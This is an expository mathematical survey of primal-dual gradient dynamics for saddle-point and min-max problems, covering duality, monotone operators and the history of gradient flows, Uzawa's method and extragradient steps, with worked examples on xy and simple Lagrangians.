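# Primal-dual gradient dynamics for saddle-point and min-max problems

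## Saddle points, where they arise, and how nearness to one is measured

Primal-dual gradient dynamics are methods for solving saddle-point problems, also called min-max problems. These problems involve a function f of two groups of variables, x and y. A solution is a pair (x, y) at which changing x alone cannot lower f and changing y alone cannot raise it. The methods search for such a pair by moving x down the slope of f while moving y up it. Saddle-point problems arise in constrained optimisation, two-player games and the training of some machine-learning models. The terms "primal" and "dual" come from constrained optimisation, where the primal variables x are the quantities to choose and the dual variables y are weights on the constraints.

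The name comes from the graph of x² − y², which looks like a riding saddle near the origin, curving up along the x-axis and down along the y-axis. Calculus courses use "saddle point" for any flat point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. Optimisation needs a narrower definition that specifies which variable is minimised over and which is maximised over. The graph of y² − x² is the same saddle rotated by 90 degrees, but the origin does not solve the problem of minimising over x and maximising over y, because it is a maximum in x.

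### Convexity, and who moves first

A function h is convex when the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. If h has a gradient ∇h (the vector of its partial derivatives), an equivalent condition is that every tangent stays on or below the graph:

h(b) ≥ h(a) + ⟨∇h(a), b − a⟩ for all a and b,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It follows at once that wherever the gradient of a convex function is zero, the function is at its lowest value anywhere. A function is concave when its negative is convex. A function f(x, y) is convex-concave when it is convex in x for each fixed y and concave in y for each fixed x. A saddle point of f is a pair (x*, y*) with

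f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y.

In *Mathematical Essentials for Convex Optimization*, Kilinç-Karzan and Nemirovski interpret the definition of a saddle point as a zero-sum game. Player one picks x, player two picks y, and player one pays f(x, y) to player two. At a saddle point, neither player would gain by switching alone, even after learning the other's choice.

Away from that happy case the order of play matters. If player one commits first, player two answers with the y that costs player one most, so the best player one can do is the min-max, the minimum over x of the maximum over y of f(x, y). If player two commits first, the result is the max-min. Moving second can only help, which suggests

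max-min ≤ min-max,

and the proof takes one line. For any x and y, the lowest value of f(·, y) is at most f(x, y), which is at most the highest value of f(x, ·). So every number of the first sort lies below every number of the second sort, and the largest of the one cannot exceed the smallest of the other. (Where no largest or smallest value exists, the least upper bound or greatest lower bound takes its place.) The argument uses no convexity at all.

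The min-max and max-min values are equal only under certain conditions. Kilinç-Karzan and Nemirovski give the example f(x, y) = (x − y)² with both variables between 0 and 1. If y is chosen first, player one can set x = y, so the max-min is 0. If x is chosen first, player two picks the endpoint farther from x, so player one's best choice is x = 1/2 and the min-max is 1/4. The function is convex in y rather than concave, and it has no saddle point. In general, a saddle point exists exactly when the min-max and max-min problems both have solutions and their values are equal. Any solution x* of the min-max problem and any solution y* of the max-min problem then form a saddle point.

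### Matrix games and von Neumann's theorem

In a matrix game, each player has a finite list of moves, and a table A records what player one pays for each combination. In matching pennies, for example, each player lays down a coin, and player one pays 1 if the faces match and receives 1 if they differ. Whoever shows a coin first loses, so the min-max is 1 and the max-min is −1.

The difference disappears once the players may randomise. If player one chooses moves with probabilities p and player two with probabilities q, the expected payment is pᵀAq, which is linear in p and linear in q separately. For every finite table A,

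max over q of min over p of pᵀAq = min over p of max over q of pᵀAq,

a theorem that von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). In matching pennies, let x be twice player one's probability of showing heads, minus 1, and let y be the same quantity for player two. The expected payment then works out to exactly xy, with x and y between −1 and 1. The saddle point is (0, 0), where both players toss fair coins and the average payment is zero.

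When x and y can take any real values, the function f(x, y) = xy is the standard test case for gradient methods on saddle-point problems. It is the simplest bilinear problem, meaning that f is linear in x and in y separately, and its only saddle point is still (0, 0).

*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces how von Neumann reduced real games to this simple model. He defined a strategy as a complete plan for every situation that could come up, so that a whole game of chess becomes one simultaneous choice by each player, and he replaced chance events by expected values. Kjeldsen also argues, against earlier historians, that von Neumann did not at first see the minimax theorem as a result about linear inequalities or fixed points. He made those connections gradually between 1928 and 1944.

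The result extends beyond tables. Kilinç-Karzan and Nemirovski prove a version, which they credit to Sion and Kakutani, that guarantees a saddle point when x and y range over closed, bounded, convex sets and f is continuous and convex-concave. When only one of the sets is bounded, max-min and min-max are still equal, but a saddle point may not exist. For instance, f(x, y) = −e^(−y) increases toward 0 as y grows but never reaches it. Problems on the whole space have no such guarantee, and theorems about them usually assume that a saddle point exists.

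### Constraints and their multipliers

Constrained optimisation produces saddle points by a less obvious route. Suppose the task is to minimise a cost c(x) subject to inequality constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and equality constraints hⱼ(x) = 0. The Lagrangian adds each constraint function to the cost with a coefficient, its multiplier:

ℒ(x, λ, ν) = c(x) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(x) + Σ νⱼhⱼ(x), with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

A simple example is minimising x²/2 subject to x = 1. The Lagrangian is x²/2 + λ(x − 1), where the multiplier λ can take either sign because the constraint is an equality. Suppose an opponent sees x and then chooses λ to make the Lagrangian as large as possible. They can make it arbitrarily large unless x = 1, when the λ term vanishes and the Lagrangian equals 1/2. Minimising the worst case over x is therefore equivalent to solving the original problem, with an infinite penalty for violating the constraint.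 The lecture notes *Games and Duality* make the general point that anyone trying to solve a constrained problem is already player one in a game.

The dual problem reverses the order, minimising over x first and then maximising over λ. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is lowest at x = −λ, where it equals −λ²/2 − λ. The maximum of this expression is 1/2, at λ = −1. This is the same value as in the primal problem, and the saddle point is (x, λ) = (1, −1).

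In the language of Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, the inequality max-min ≤ min-max becomes weak duality: the best dual value never exceeds the best cost, whether or not the problem is convex. Strong duality is equality of the two, and it can fail. For convex problems a common guarantee is Slater's condition, which asks for some point that meets the equality constraints, which must be linear, and satisfies the inequalities strictly. The solutions are then exactly the points x for which multipliers exist that meet the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

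- x satisfies the constraints;
- each λᵢ is at least 0;
- each product λᵢgᵢ(x) is 0, so that a constraint with slack has a zero multiplier;
- the gradient of the Lagrangian in x is 0.

For the small example these shrink to x = 1 and x + λ = 0.

A multiplier also measures how quickly the best cost changes as its constraint shifts. If the requirement becomes x = 1 + v, the best cost becomes (1 + v)²/2, whose derivative at v = 0 is 1, which is minus the multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive the same relation in general, provided the best cost varies smoothly with v. *Games and Duality* interprets multipliers as prices. Let gᵢ(x) be the amount of resource i that a plan uses beyond the available stock, and let the planner buy or sell any amount of the resource at price λᵢ. Under convexity, there are prices at which some plan is cheapest both for a planner who ignores the limits and among the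 plans that respect them. Without convexity, such prices need not exist.

### Training against an adversary

Min-max problems also arise in machine learning when a model is trained against an adversary. Here x represents the model's parameters, y what the adversary controls, and f the model's loss. The trainer wants a small loss in the worst case. Whether the problem is convex-concave depends on what the adversary may do.

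Suppose the adversary picks one of several convex losses f₀(x), …, f_N(x), perhaps one for each group of users. If the adversary instead chooses probabilities y₀, …, y_N, the expected loss is Σ yᵢfᵢ(x), which is convex in x and linear in y. For convex losses on a closed, bounded, convex set, Kilinç-Karzan and Nemirovski prove that for some fixed weights y, the minimum of this sum over x equals the smallest achievable worst-case loss, so the adversary affects the optimal value only as a reweighting of the data would.

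An adversary who tampers with the inputs is harder to handle. Suppose a model predicts v by multiplying an input u by x, and the adversary shifts the input by y. The squared error (x(u + y) − v)² is convex in y, the same property that left (x − y)² without a saddle point. If the model is a neural network, the error is usually no longer convex in its parameters x. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data, belong to this harder class.

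### The gradient operator

For the convex-concave problems one vector field carries nearly all the theory. Write z = (x, y) and define the gradient operator

F(z) = (gradient of f in x, minus the gradient of f in y).

The minus sign turns player two's ascent into a descent, so both players move along −F. If f is convex-concave and the variables are unconstrained, F(z) = 0 exactly at the saddle points, because a zero gradient is enough for a minimum in x and a maximum in y. With constraints, F need not be zero at a solution on the boundary. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) gives the usual replacement, a variational inequality in which z* is a saddle point exactly when ⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every permitted z. This means that no permitted direction makes progress to first order.

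The property that makes F tractable is monotonicity:

⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and w.

Rockafellar (1970), in *Monotone Operators Associated with Saddle-functions and Minimax Problems*, proved it in a few lines, without even assuming that gradients exist. With gradients the argument runs as follows. Let z = (x, y) and w = (u, v), and write down four tangent inequalities, two from convexity in x and two from concavity in y:

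f(u, y) ≥ f(x, y) + ⟨∇ₓf(x, y), u − x⟩

f(x, v) ≥ f(u, v) + ⟨∇ₓf(u, v), x − u⟩

−f(x, v) ≥ −f(x, y) − ⟨∇ᵧf(x, y), v − y⟩

−f(u, y) ≥ −f(u, v) − ⟨∇ᵧf(u, v), y − v⟩

Adding these inequalities cancels all the values of f and leaves 0 ≥ ⟨F(z), w − z⟩ + ⟨F(w), z − w⟩, which rearranges to the monotonicity of F.

For a convex function of x alone, F is the gradient, and monotonicity means that the slope never decreases. With two players, F is generally not the gradient of any function. For f = xy, F(x, y) = (y, −x), which is the position vector rotated by 90 degrees. The inner product in the definition is then always zero, so the monotonicity inequality holds with equality. For the Lagrangian x²/2 + λ(x − 1), which is curved in x but linear in λ, F is (x + λ, 1 − x) and the inner product equals the squared difference in x.

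Two constants measure how well F behaves. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast it can change: ‖F(z) − F(w)‖ ≤ L‖z − w‖, where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. The constant μ measures curvature. A function is strongly convex-concave when, for some μ > 0, it remains convex in x after the subtraction of (μ/2)‖x‖² and concave in y after the addition of (μ/2)‖y‖². Monotonicity then strengthens to

⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ μ‖z − w‖²,

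and there is at most one saddle point. The condition number κ = L/μ compares the two constants, and a large κ means a slow problem. The function xy has L = 1 and μ = 0. The Lagrangian has L ≈ 1.62 and also μ = 0, because every Lagrangian is linear in its multipliers. Neither example has a finite κ, so theorems that assume strong convexity-concavity do not cover them. Adding x²/20 − y²/20 to xy gives μ = 0.1 and κ of about 10.

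### The step and the flow

The obvious method follows −F. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) does so in steps of size η > 0:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)).

Both variables move at once, each using the other's old value. (An alternating version lets y respond to the new x.) As η shrinks, the steps approach a continuous motion, the primal-dual gradient flow:

dz/dt = −F(z).

*New Versions of Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "primal-dual gradient dynamics" for both the GDA step and the flow. On xy, GDA sends (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), and the flow is dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x. On the Lagrangian, the flow is dx/dt = −(x + λ), dλ/dt = x − 1, so the multiplier λ rises while x is above the permitted amount of 1 and falls while x is below it. When the variables are unconstrained, the step and the flow are stationary exactly where F is zero. Monotonicity alone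 does not determine whether they converge to such a point from elsewhere.

### Measures of progress

The distance to a saddle point, ‖z − z*‖, is the most direct measure of nearness, but computing it requires knowing z*, so it is mainly useful in proofs.

The primal-dual gap needs no knowledge of z*:

gap(x, y) = (highest value of f(x, ·)) − (lowest value of f(·, y)).

In a game, the duality gap is the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply to the other's current strategy. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a saddle point. For matching pennies, with x and y between −1 and 1, it equals |x| + |y|.

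The same measure fails on the whole plane. If x is not 0, xy′ has no upper bound over y′, and if y is not 0, x′y has no lower bound over x′. The gap of xy is therefore infinite everywhere except at the origin, so it can't distinguish points near the origin from points far away. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Zheng, Li and So, 2026) uses the standard remedy, a restricted gap, in which x′ and y′ range only over closed, bounded sets that contain a saddle point. If both range between −R and R, the restricted gap of xy is R(|x| + |y|), which is finite and shrinks to 0 as (x, y) approaches the origin.

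The sets have to be roomy. If they contained nothing but the saddle point itself, the restricted gap of xy would be zero everywhere. When (x, y) lies in the interior of the sets and f is convex-concave, a zero restricted gap does guarantee a saddle point. For the Lagrangian example, let λ′ stay within R of −1 and let x′ range over an interval wide enough to include −λ. The restricted gap comes to

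(x − 1)²/2 + R|x − 1| + (λ + 1)²/2,

so R sets how heavily the measure punishes a violated constraint.

A third measure is the norm ‖F(z)‖, which requires no further maximisation or minimisation to evaluate at the current point. A result in *Monotone Operator Theory in Convex Optimization* (2018), written in the notation used here, is that F(z) = (a, b) exactly when z is a saddle point of the tilted function f(x, y) − ⟨a, x⟩ + ⟨b, y⟩. A point with small ‖F(z)‖ is therefore an exact solution of a slightly different problem.

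How far do the measures agree? In the unconstrained strongly convex-concave case,

μ‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖F(z)‖ ≤ L‖z − z*‖,

so ‖F(z)‖/L is never more than the distance to the saddle point and never less than the distance divided by κ. Without strong curvature the lower bound disappears. For f = x⁴ − y⁴ the point (0.1, 0) lies 0.1 from the saddle point, while F has length only 0.004 there. A small norm does always force a small restricted gap, because the tangent inequalities bound the gap by ‖F(z)‖ times the largest distance from z to a competing point. Published rates for different measures are therefore not directly comparable.

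### Which point counts, and what the method can observe

The points z(0), z(1), z(2), … that a method produces are called its iterates. A guarantee after T steps may apply to the last iterate, the averaged iterate, or the best iterate. The last iterate is the final point, and the averaged iterate, which many papers call "ergodic", is the mean of all the points so far. The best iterate is the point with the lowest value of the chosen measure.

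The last, average and best iterates can differ completely. Suppose that on the function xy a method visits (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The average is the saddle point, but every iterate is at distance 1 from it. So proving that the averages converge does not prove that the iterates do. Many methods deliberately return an average, so Zheng and colleagues overstate the case for studying last iterates when they say that optimisation algorithms always return the final point. But averaging relies on convexity. Without it, as with neural networks, the mean of several good parameter settings may be bad. To pick the best iterate, a method must be able to compute the measure of nearness. With exact gradients it can easily compute ‖F(z)‖, but it cannot compute the distance to an unknown saddle point.

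Gradients are often inexact. When f is an average over a large dataset, a method usually estimates F from a few examples at a time. The standard model is a stochastic gradient oracle, which returns F(z) + ζ when queried at z. The noise ζ has mean zero given the past, and the expected value of ‖ζ‖² is at most a constant σ². Zheng and colleagues note that their analysis also allows noise that grows with distance from the solutions, which is more realistic on unbounded domains.

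The saddle form can suit such sampling, for example in reinforcement learning. GTD2 estimates the future reward that a fixed policy will collect, and Lee and colleagues describe it as a noisy version of GDA. The underlying objective is a squared error containing the inverse of a matrix of averages, and inverting a sampled matrix does not give the right inverse on average. An equivalent saddle-point problem has no inverse, and the averages enter it linearly, so single samples give gradient estimates with the correct mean.

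Noise does not necessarily shrink as the iterates approach a saddle point. At the saddle point, F is zero but the oracle still returns ζ, so GDA with a fixed step moves away. Averaging m independent samples from the oracle at the same point reduces the variance bound to σ²/m but requires m queries, so noisy methods should be compared by oracle calls as well as steps.

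## 1951 to 1958: Gradient motion toward a saddle point in continuous time

Economists devised the primal-dual gradient flow as a model of how prices might guide production. In 1949 Paul Samuelson studied such a price mechanism for linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Uzawa (1960), in *Market Mechanisms and Mathematical Programming*, credits Samuelson with the first step and links the method to tâtonnement, Léon Walras's account of how trial prices reach equilibrium. On linear problems, however, the quantities and prices in Samuelson's mechanism oscillated with constant amplitude instead of converging.

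Arrow and Hurwicz (1951), in *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, took the idea to nonlinear problems. Their paper, written for the RAND Corporation, treats the Lagrangian as the payoff of a game in which each player follows their own gradient. Activity levels and prices cannot be negative, so the flow needs a rule at zero. With signs changed to match the convention that x minimises and y maximises, it is

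dxᵢ/dt = −∂f/∂xᵢ, or 0 if xᵢ = 0 and ∂f/∂xᵢ > 0;

dyⱼ/dt = ∂f/∂yⱼ, or 0 if yⱼ = 0 and ∂f/∂yⱼ < 0.

The exceptions hold a variable at zero whenever moving along its gradient would make it negative. When f is a Lagrangian, y is the list of multipliers and ∂f/∂yⱼ is gⱼ(x), the excess demand for resource j.

Arrow and Hurwicz imagined an economy with a manager for each production activity, a price-fixing authority for each good, and a central board that announces each activity's marginal value to society. A manager expands an activity at a rate equal to this marginal value minus the activity's marginal cost at current prices. The authority for a good adjusts its price according to excess demand. Each manager needs to know only their own technology, and each authority only its own market.

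### Why the distance to a saddle point never grows

Let V = ½‖z − z*‖², half the squared distance to a saddle point z* = (x*, y*). Without the rule at zero, the flow gives

dV/dt = −⟨∇ₓf(x, y), x − x*⟩ + ⟨∇ᵧf(x, y), y − y*⟩.

By convexity in x, the first term is at most f(x*, y) − f(x, y). By concavity in y, the second is at most f(x, y) − f(x, y*). Adding them gives

dV/dt ≤ f(x*, y) − f(x, y*) ≤ 0,

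by the definition of a saddle point. The rule at zero does no harm. If it holds xᵢ at 0, it removes the term xᵢ*·∂f/∂xᵢ from dV/dt, and that term was not negative. The same goes for y.

So V is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases along the motion. That keeps the path in a bounded region, but its distance from the saddle point may level off above zero. For f = xy, the bound f(0, y) − f(x, 0) is 0, and the path circles the origin at its starting distance.

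Curvature in one of the variables is enough to break the circle. Take the earlier example of minimising x²/2 subject to x = 1, with Lagrangian x²/2 + λ(x − 1) and saddle point (1, −1). Write u = x − 1 and v = λ + 1 for the errors. The flow becomes

du/dt = −u − v, dv/dt = u.

The eigenvalues s of this linear system satisfy s² + s + 1 = 0, so s = (−1 ± i√3)/2. The real part makes the errors decay like e^(−t/2), and the imaginary part makes them rotate. A full turn takes about 7.3 units of time and shrinks the errors by a factor of about 38.

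Here dV/dt = −(x − 1)², so the distance stops falling whenever x passes through 1, even if λ is still far from −1. But x cannot stay at 1 while v is nonzero, because v immediately pushes it away. A general proof of convergence has to deal with such pauses.

Suppose that f is strictly convex in x, so that its graph in x contains no straight segments. Then f(x, y*) is greater than f(x*, y*) whenever x differs from x*, and V can stop decreasing only when x = x*. Since the path is bounded, it keeps returning arbitrarily close to some point w. V has a limit, so by continuity a flow started at w would stay at a constant distance from z*. Along that flow, x must stay at x*, so the gradient in x is zero, and y must stay among the maximisers of f(x*, ·). Therefore w is a saddle point, and the path's distance to w cannot grow either. Since the path comes arbitrarily close to w, it converges to w. The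 same argument works if f is instead strictly concave in y.

### From a local theorem to a global one

The 1951 theorem was local. Arrow and Hurwicz assumed that f was linear in y, that it had strict curvature in the coordinates of x not held at zero, and that no variable sat at zero with a zero slope. Under these conditions, if a path starts close enough to the saddle point, x(t) converges to x*, and every limit point of y(t) forms a saddle point with x*. Much of the proof shows that the flow has a unique solution, because the standard existence theorems assume continuity and the flow's velocity jumps when a variable reaches zero.

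The Japanese economist T. Kose wanted convergence from any starting point, partly for a practical reason. *Solutions of Saddle Value Problems by Differential Equations* (Kose, 1956) reports building a fast electronic analog computer that solves programming problems and also serves as a model of economic equilibrium. A Japanese forerunner of the article, *鞍點問題の微分方程式解法* (1955), contains the distance argument for arbitrary nonnegative starting points and shows that trajectories in bilinear problems oscillate forever on a sphere around the saddle point.

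Kose's proof has a gap because, except in the bilinear case, it treats every point where the distance stops falling as a saddle point. The example above is a counterexample, because the distance stops falling at x = 1 for any λ. Toshima (戸島, 1961), in *Concave Programming の Gradient Method について(1)*, also found Kose's proof unsatisfactory in one or two places and credited Uzawa with an attempt to make it rigorous. Toshima thought that problems still remained and gave a further proof along the lines of the limit-point argument.

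Uzawa's global result dates from an unpublished note of 1955, which became a chapter of *Studies in Linear and Non-linear Programming* (1958), the book by Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa that later authors usually cite for the method. Mizoguchi's review (溝口, 1960), *線型および非線型計画に関する諸研究*, describes the chapters as building from the local theorem to Uzawa's global theorem under strict curvature, and then to an extension by Arrow and Hurwicz to weaker assumptions that cover linear programmes. Mizoguchi also notes that these chapters assume that a saddle point exists. Theorems giving convergence rates for the flow came decades later.

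### Repairs for linear problems

Strict curvature excludes the linear programmes that Samuelson began with. Replace the cost x²/2 in the example by x, still with the constraint x = 1. The Lagrangian is x + λ(x − 1), its saddle point is again (1, −1), and the errors obey

du/dt = −v, dv/dt = u.

The eigenvalues are ±i, so the path circles for ever. From (0, 0), for instance, it stays at distance √2.

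One repair is to add a penalty (ρ/2)(x − 1)² with ρ > 0, which gives what is now called an augmented Lagrangian. The penalty and its slope are both zero at x = 1, so the saddle point does not move. The errors now obey

du/dt = −ρu − v, dv/dt = u,

and the eigenvalues solve s² + ρs + 1 = 0. Both have negative real parts for every ρ > 0, so the flow converges. With ρ = 1 the motion of the errors is identical to that for the cost x²/2. The decay is fastest at ρ = 2, where both eigenvalues are −1. A heavier penalty slows it down: at ρ = 10 one eigenvalue is about −0.1, because x stays so close to 1 that λ receives little correction.

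Arrow and Hurwicz got their curvature by bending the constraints. In their 1951 paper they replaced each gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 by

(1 + gⱼ(x))^(1+k) − 1 ≤ 0, with k > 0,

choosing units in which 1 + gⱼ stays positive. The new constraint permits exactly the same points as the old one, but it is curved even when gⱼ is linear. Consider minimising x subject to x ≥ 1. The modified Lagrangian is x + λ((2 − x)^(1+k) − 1), with its saddle point at x = 1 and λ = 1/(1 + k). Near that point the eigenvalues solve s² + ks + (1 + k)² = 0, so the errors decay like e^(−kt/2). With k = 0 the path would circle.

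In economic terms, both repairs can be read as making the price respond to current demand. In the unmodified flow, x responds only to the multiplier, which accumulates past excess demand. Under the penalty, x responds to the price λ + ρ(x − 1), which also includes the current excess. Under the power modification, the price is (1 + k)λⱼ(1 + gⱼ)^k, which also rises as soon as demand rises. This immediate response damps the oscillation. The power modification adds curvature in proportion to the multiplier, so it adds none where the multiplier is zero, whereas the curvature from the quadratic penalty for an equality constraint does not depend on λ.

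The power modification at first had only a local guarantee, but Arrow and Hurwicz stated a global one in *On Gradient Methods for Approaching Constrained Maxima* (1957). In minimisation form, they replaced gⱼ with φ(gⱼ), where φ is strictly increasing and strictly convex and φ(0) = 0. If the cost and constraint functions are convex and analytic (equal to their own power series near each point) and the solution is unique, x(t) converges to it from any starting point. This result covers linear programmes. The power function meets these conditions on φ only while every 1 + gⱼ remains positive, so they also proposed a function without that restriction.

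An appendix by T. Marschak reports trials on RAND's Johnniac computer. With k = 2, for a linear programme with three variables and three constraints, the squared distance to the saddle point fell from about 33 to about 0.00004 in 700 steps. At roughly four seconds a step, that took about three-quarters of an hour. Marschak knew the solution in advance and used the distance argument to check the program. One rule for stopping variables at zero made the distance fluctuate instead of falling steadily, so Marschak rejected it.

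Kose's 1955 paper has a different repair, which leaves the problem as it is and changes the motion. Each variable responds to its gradient plus the gradient's rate of change. On f = xy this gives

dx/dt = −(y + dy/dt), dy/dt = x + dx/dt.

Solving for the velocities gives dx/dt = −(x + y)/2 and dy/dt = (x − y)/2, with eigenvalues (−1 ± i)/2, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. Kose proved convergence in this way for the linear case. Since y + dy/dt is roughly y's value one unit of time later, each player reacts to a forecast of the other's position. Discrete-time look-ahead methods later used the same idea.

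### Uzawa's method

A digital computer has to take finite steps. Uzawa, in *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, a chapter of the 1958 book, compares two ways of taking them. One is GDA with negative values reset to zero, so that x and the multipliers step together. The other, which now carries Uzawa's name, finds the best x for the current multipliers exactly and steps only the multipliers:

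x(t) = the minimiser of ℒ(x, λ(t)) over x,

λᵢ(t+1) = max{0, λᵢ(t) + ηgᵢ(x(t))}.

Uzawa interprets x(t) as the most profitable production plan at the current prices, which then rise or fall in proportion to excess demand.

The cost x²/2 with the constraint x = 1 shows the difference. Here λ may take either sign, so the reset to zero drops out. The exact minimiser is x = −λ, so each step of Uzawa's method multiplies the error λ + 1 by 1 − η. The method converges for any η between 0 and 2, and η = 1 reaches the solution in one step. The errors do not rotate, because x no longer lags behind λ. Under GDA the errors rotate, and each step multiplies their size by √(1 − η + η²) on average. GDA therefore converges only for η < 1, and even the best choice, η = 1/2, removes only about 13% of the error per step. But each step of Uzawa's method requires a complete minimisation over x. For quadratic costs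 with linear constraints this takes little computation, since the matrices in Uzawa's formulas can be computed once beforehand.

For joint steps, Uzawa assumed a strictly convex cost, convex constraints and a point that strictly satisfies the constraints. The theorem states that for any starting point and tolerance, a small enough step size makes the distance to the set of saddle points fall at every step until it is within the tolerance, and then keeps it there. This is weaker than convergence, because a smaller tolerance may require a smaller step size.

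The claim that the distance falls at every step is also wrong as stated. Minimising x²/2 subject to x ≥ 1 meets all the conditions and has its saddle point at x = 1, λ = 1. Starting from x = 1, λ = 3, one joint step leaves λ unchanged and moves x to 1 + 2η. The squared distance rises from 4 to 4 + 4η², however small η is. The proof overlooks the pauses that also caused a problem in Kose's proof. In the continuous flow the distance stays level during a pause, but a finite step taken then increases it. In this example, later steps reverse the increase when η is small. On purely linear problems the increase is never reversed, and joint steps spiral outward.

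Solving for x exactly removes the pauses. If the best x for some multipliers is already x* and no constraint with slack has a positive multiplier, then those multipliers are already correct. Uzawa could therefore prove the same kind of guarantee for the multipliers, including the fall at every step. A stronger theorem holds when the constraints are linear and the function being minimized has a positive definite matrix of second derivatives. With one fixed, sufficiently small step size, the multipliers then converge to a correct set and x(t) converges to the solution. This happens because, under these conditions, excess demand near the solution is roughly linear in the price error, so the corrections shrink with the error.

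Linear programmes need one more change, since a linear cost usually has no minimiser over unrestricted x. Uzawa adds a small quadratic term (ε/2)‖x‖² to the cost and proves that, for a linear programme with a bounded set of permitted points, every sufficiently small ε leaves the solution of the new problem an exact solution of the old one. For the cost x with the constraint x = 1, the step becomes

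λ(t+1) = λ(t) − η((1 + λ(t))/ε + 1),

which converges to λ = −1 − ε and gives x = 1 exactly. But convergence requires η < 2ε, so a very small ε forces very small steps.

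## 1970 to 1980: Discrete steps spiral outward, and look-ahead steps repair them

Uzawa's joint steps fail on linear problems, and the function f(x, y) = xy shows how quickly. A GDA step moves (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), and since the cross terms cancel, the squared distance from the saddle point at the origin becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.5, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.118 per step, or about 9.3 over 20 steps.

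The distance from the origin grows because each step follows a tangent instead of the circle. At any point z, the direction −F(z) is perpendicular to the line from the origin to z, so it is tangent to the circle through z. The continuous flow keeps turning and stays on the circle, but a discrete step goes straight and leaves it. The origin, the old point and the new point form a right triangle with legs r and ηr, and the new distance is the hypotenuse, which is longer than r.

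Smaller steps slow the growth but cannot reverse it. Covering the same 10 units of time in 200 steps of 0.05 still multiplies the distance by 1.28. Separate step sizes α for x and β for y don't help, because each step multiplies areas in the plane by 1 + αβ, so a disc of starting points can never shrink to the origin. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, prove that GDA fails on every bilinear problem with non-negative step sizes, even if they vary over time (a later section covers negative ones). A bilinear problem xᵀBy splits into independent copies of xy, each scaled by a singular value of B, and the iterates in each copy spiral outward at their own speed.

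### The implicit step

GDA uses the gradient at the point it leaves. The implicit step uses the gradient at the point it reaches:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t+1)).

Bernard Martinet introduced this step in 1970 and Rockafellar developed its general theory in 1976, under the name of the proximal point algorithm. The new point appears on both sides, so each step requires solving an equation. For xy the solution is the GDA point divided by 1 + η²:

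x(t+1) = (x − ηy)/(1 + η²), y(t+1) = (y + ηx)/(1 + η²).

Each step now divides the distance by √(1 + η²), so 20 steps at η = 0.5 reduce it to 0.107 of its starting value. The right triangle is the same as before, except that the old point is now at the far end of the tangent.

The implicit step works for any monotone F and any η > 0. Let z be the old point, z′ the new one and z* an unconstrained saddle point. Since z − z* = (z′ − z*) + ηF(z′), squaring gives

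‖z − z*‖² = ‖z′ − z*‖² + 2η⟨F(z′), z′ − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z′)‖².

Monotonicity and F(z*) = 0 make the inner product non-negative, so the distance falls unless z′ is already a saddle point.

The difficulty is in computing z′, which is the saddle point of

f(x′, y′) + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2η) − ‖y′ − y‖²/(2η).

The added terms make this subproblem strongly convex-concave, so it has exactly one solution. A larger η allows more progress per step but weakens the added terms, which brings the subproblem closer in difficulty to the original problem.

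Kose's modified flow of 1955 was already close to the implicit step. For the objective xy, its velocity at (x, y) is ((−x − y)/2, (x − y)/2), which is exactly the displacement that an implicit step with η = 1 produces from the same point.

### Extragradient

One way to solve the implicit equation is by repeated substitution. Guess that the new point is z, and the right-hand side gives the GDA point z − ηF(z). Substitute that point in turn, and the result is the extragradient step, which Galina Korpelevich published in 1976:

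w = z − ηF(z),

z′ = z − ηF(w).

The method takes a trial step from z to w, evaluates the gradient at w, and then uses that gradient to step from z. When ηL < 1, further substitutions would converge to the implicit step, but two are enough to stop GDA from spiraling outward.

On xy the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), and the new point is

((1 − η²)x − ηy, (1 − η²)y + ηx).

Each step uses two gradients and multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 whenever 0 < η < 1. At η = 0.5, 20 steps leave 0.125 of the starting distance. The best step size for this example is η = 1/√2, which leaves 0.056 after 20 steps.

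The same thing happens for every monotone F with Lipschitz constant L. Expand the squared distance from the new point to any saddle point z*:

‖z′ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(w), z − z*⟩ + η²‖F(w)‖².

Then write z − z* as (w − z*) + ηF(z). By monotonicity ⟨F(w), w − z*⟩ ≥ 0, so dropping that part can only increase the right-hand side. The remaining terms complete a square:

−2η²⟨F(w), F(z)⟩ + η²‖F(w)‖² = η²‖F(w) − F(z)‖² − η²‖F(z)‖².

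The trial point is at distance η‖F(z)‖ from z, so ‖F(w) − F(z)‖ ≤ ηL‖F(z)‖. Therefore

‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(z)‖².

If ηL < 1, every step brings the iterate closer to every saddle point, unless F(z) = 0, in which case z is already a saddle point. For the objective xy, the inequality holds with equality.

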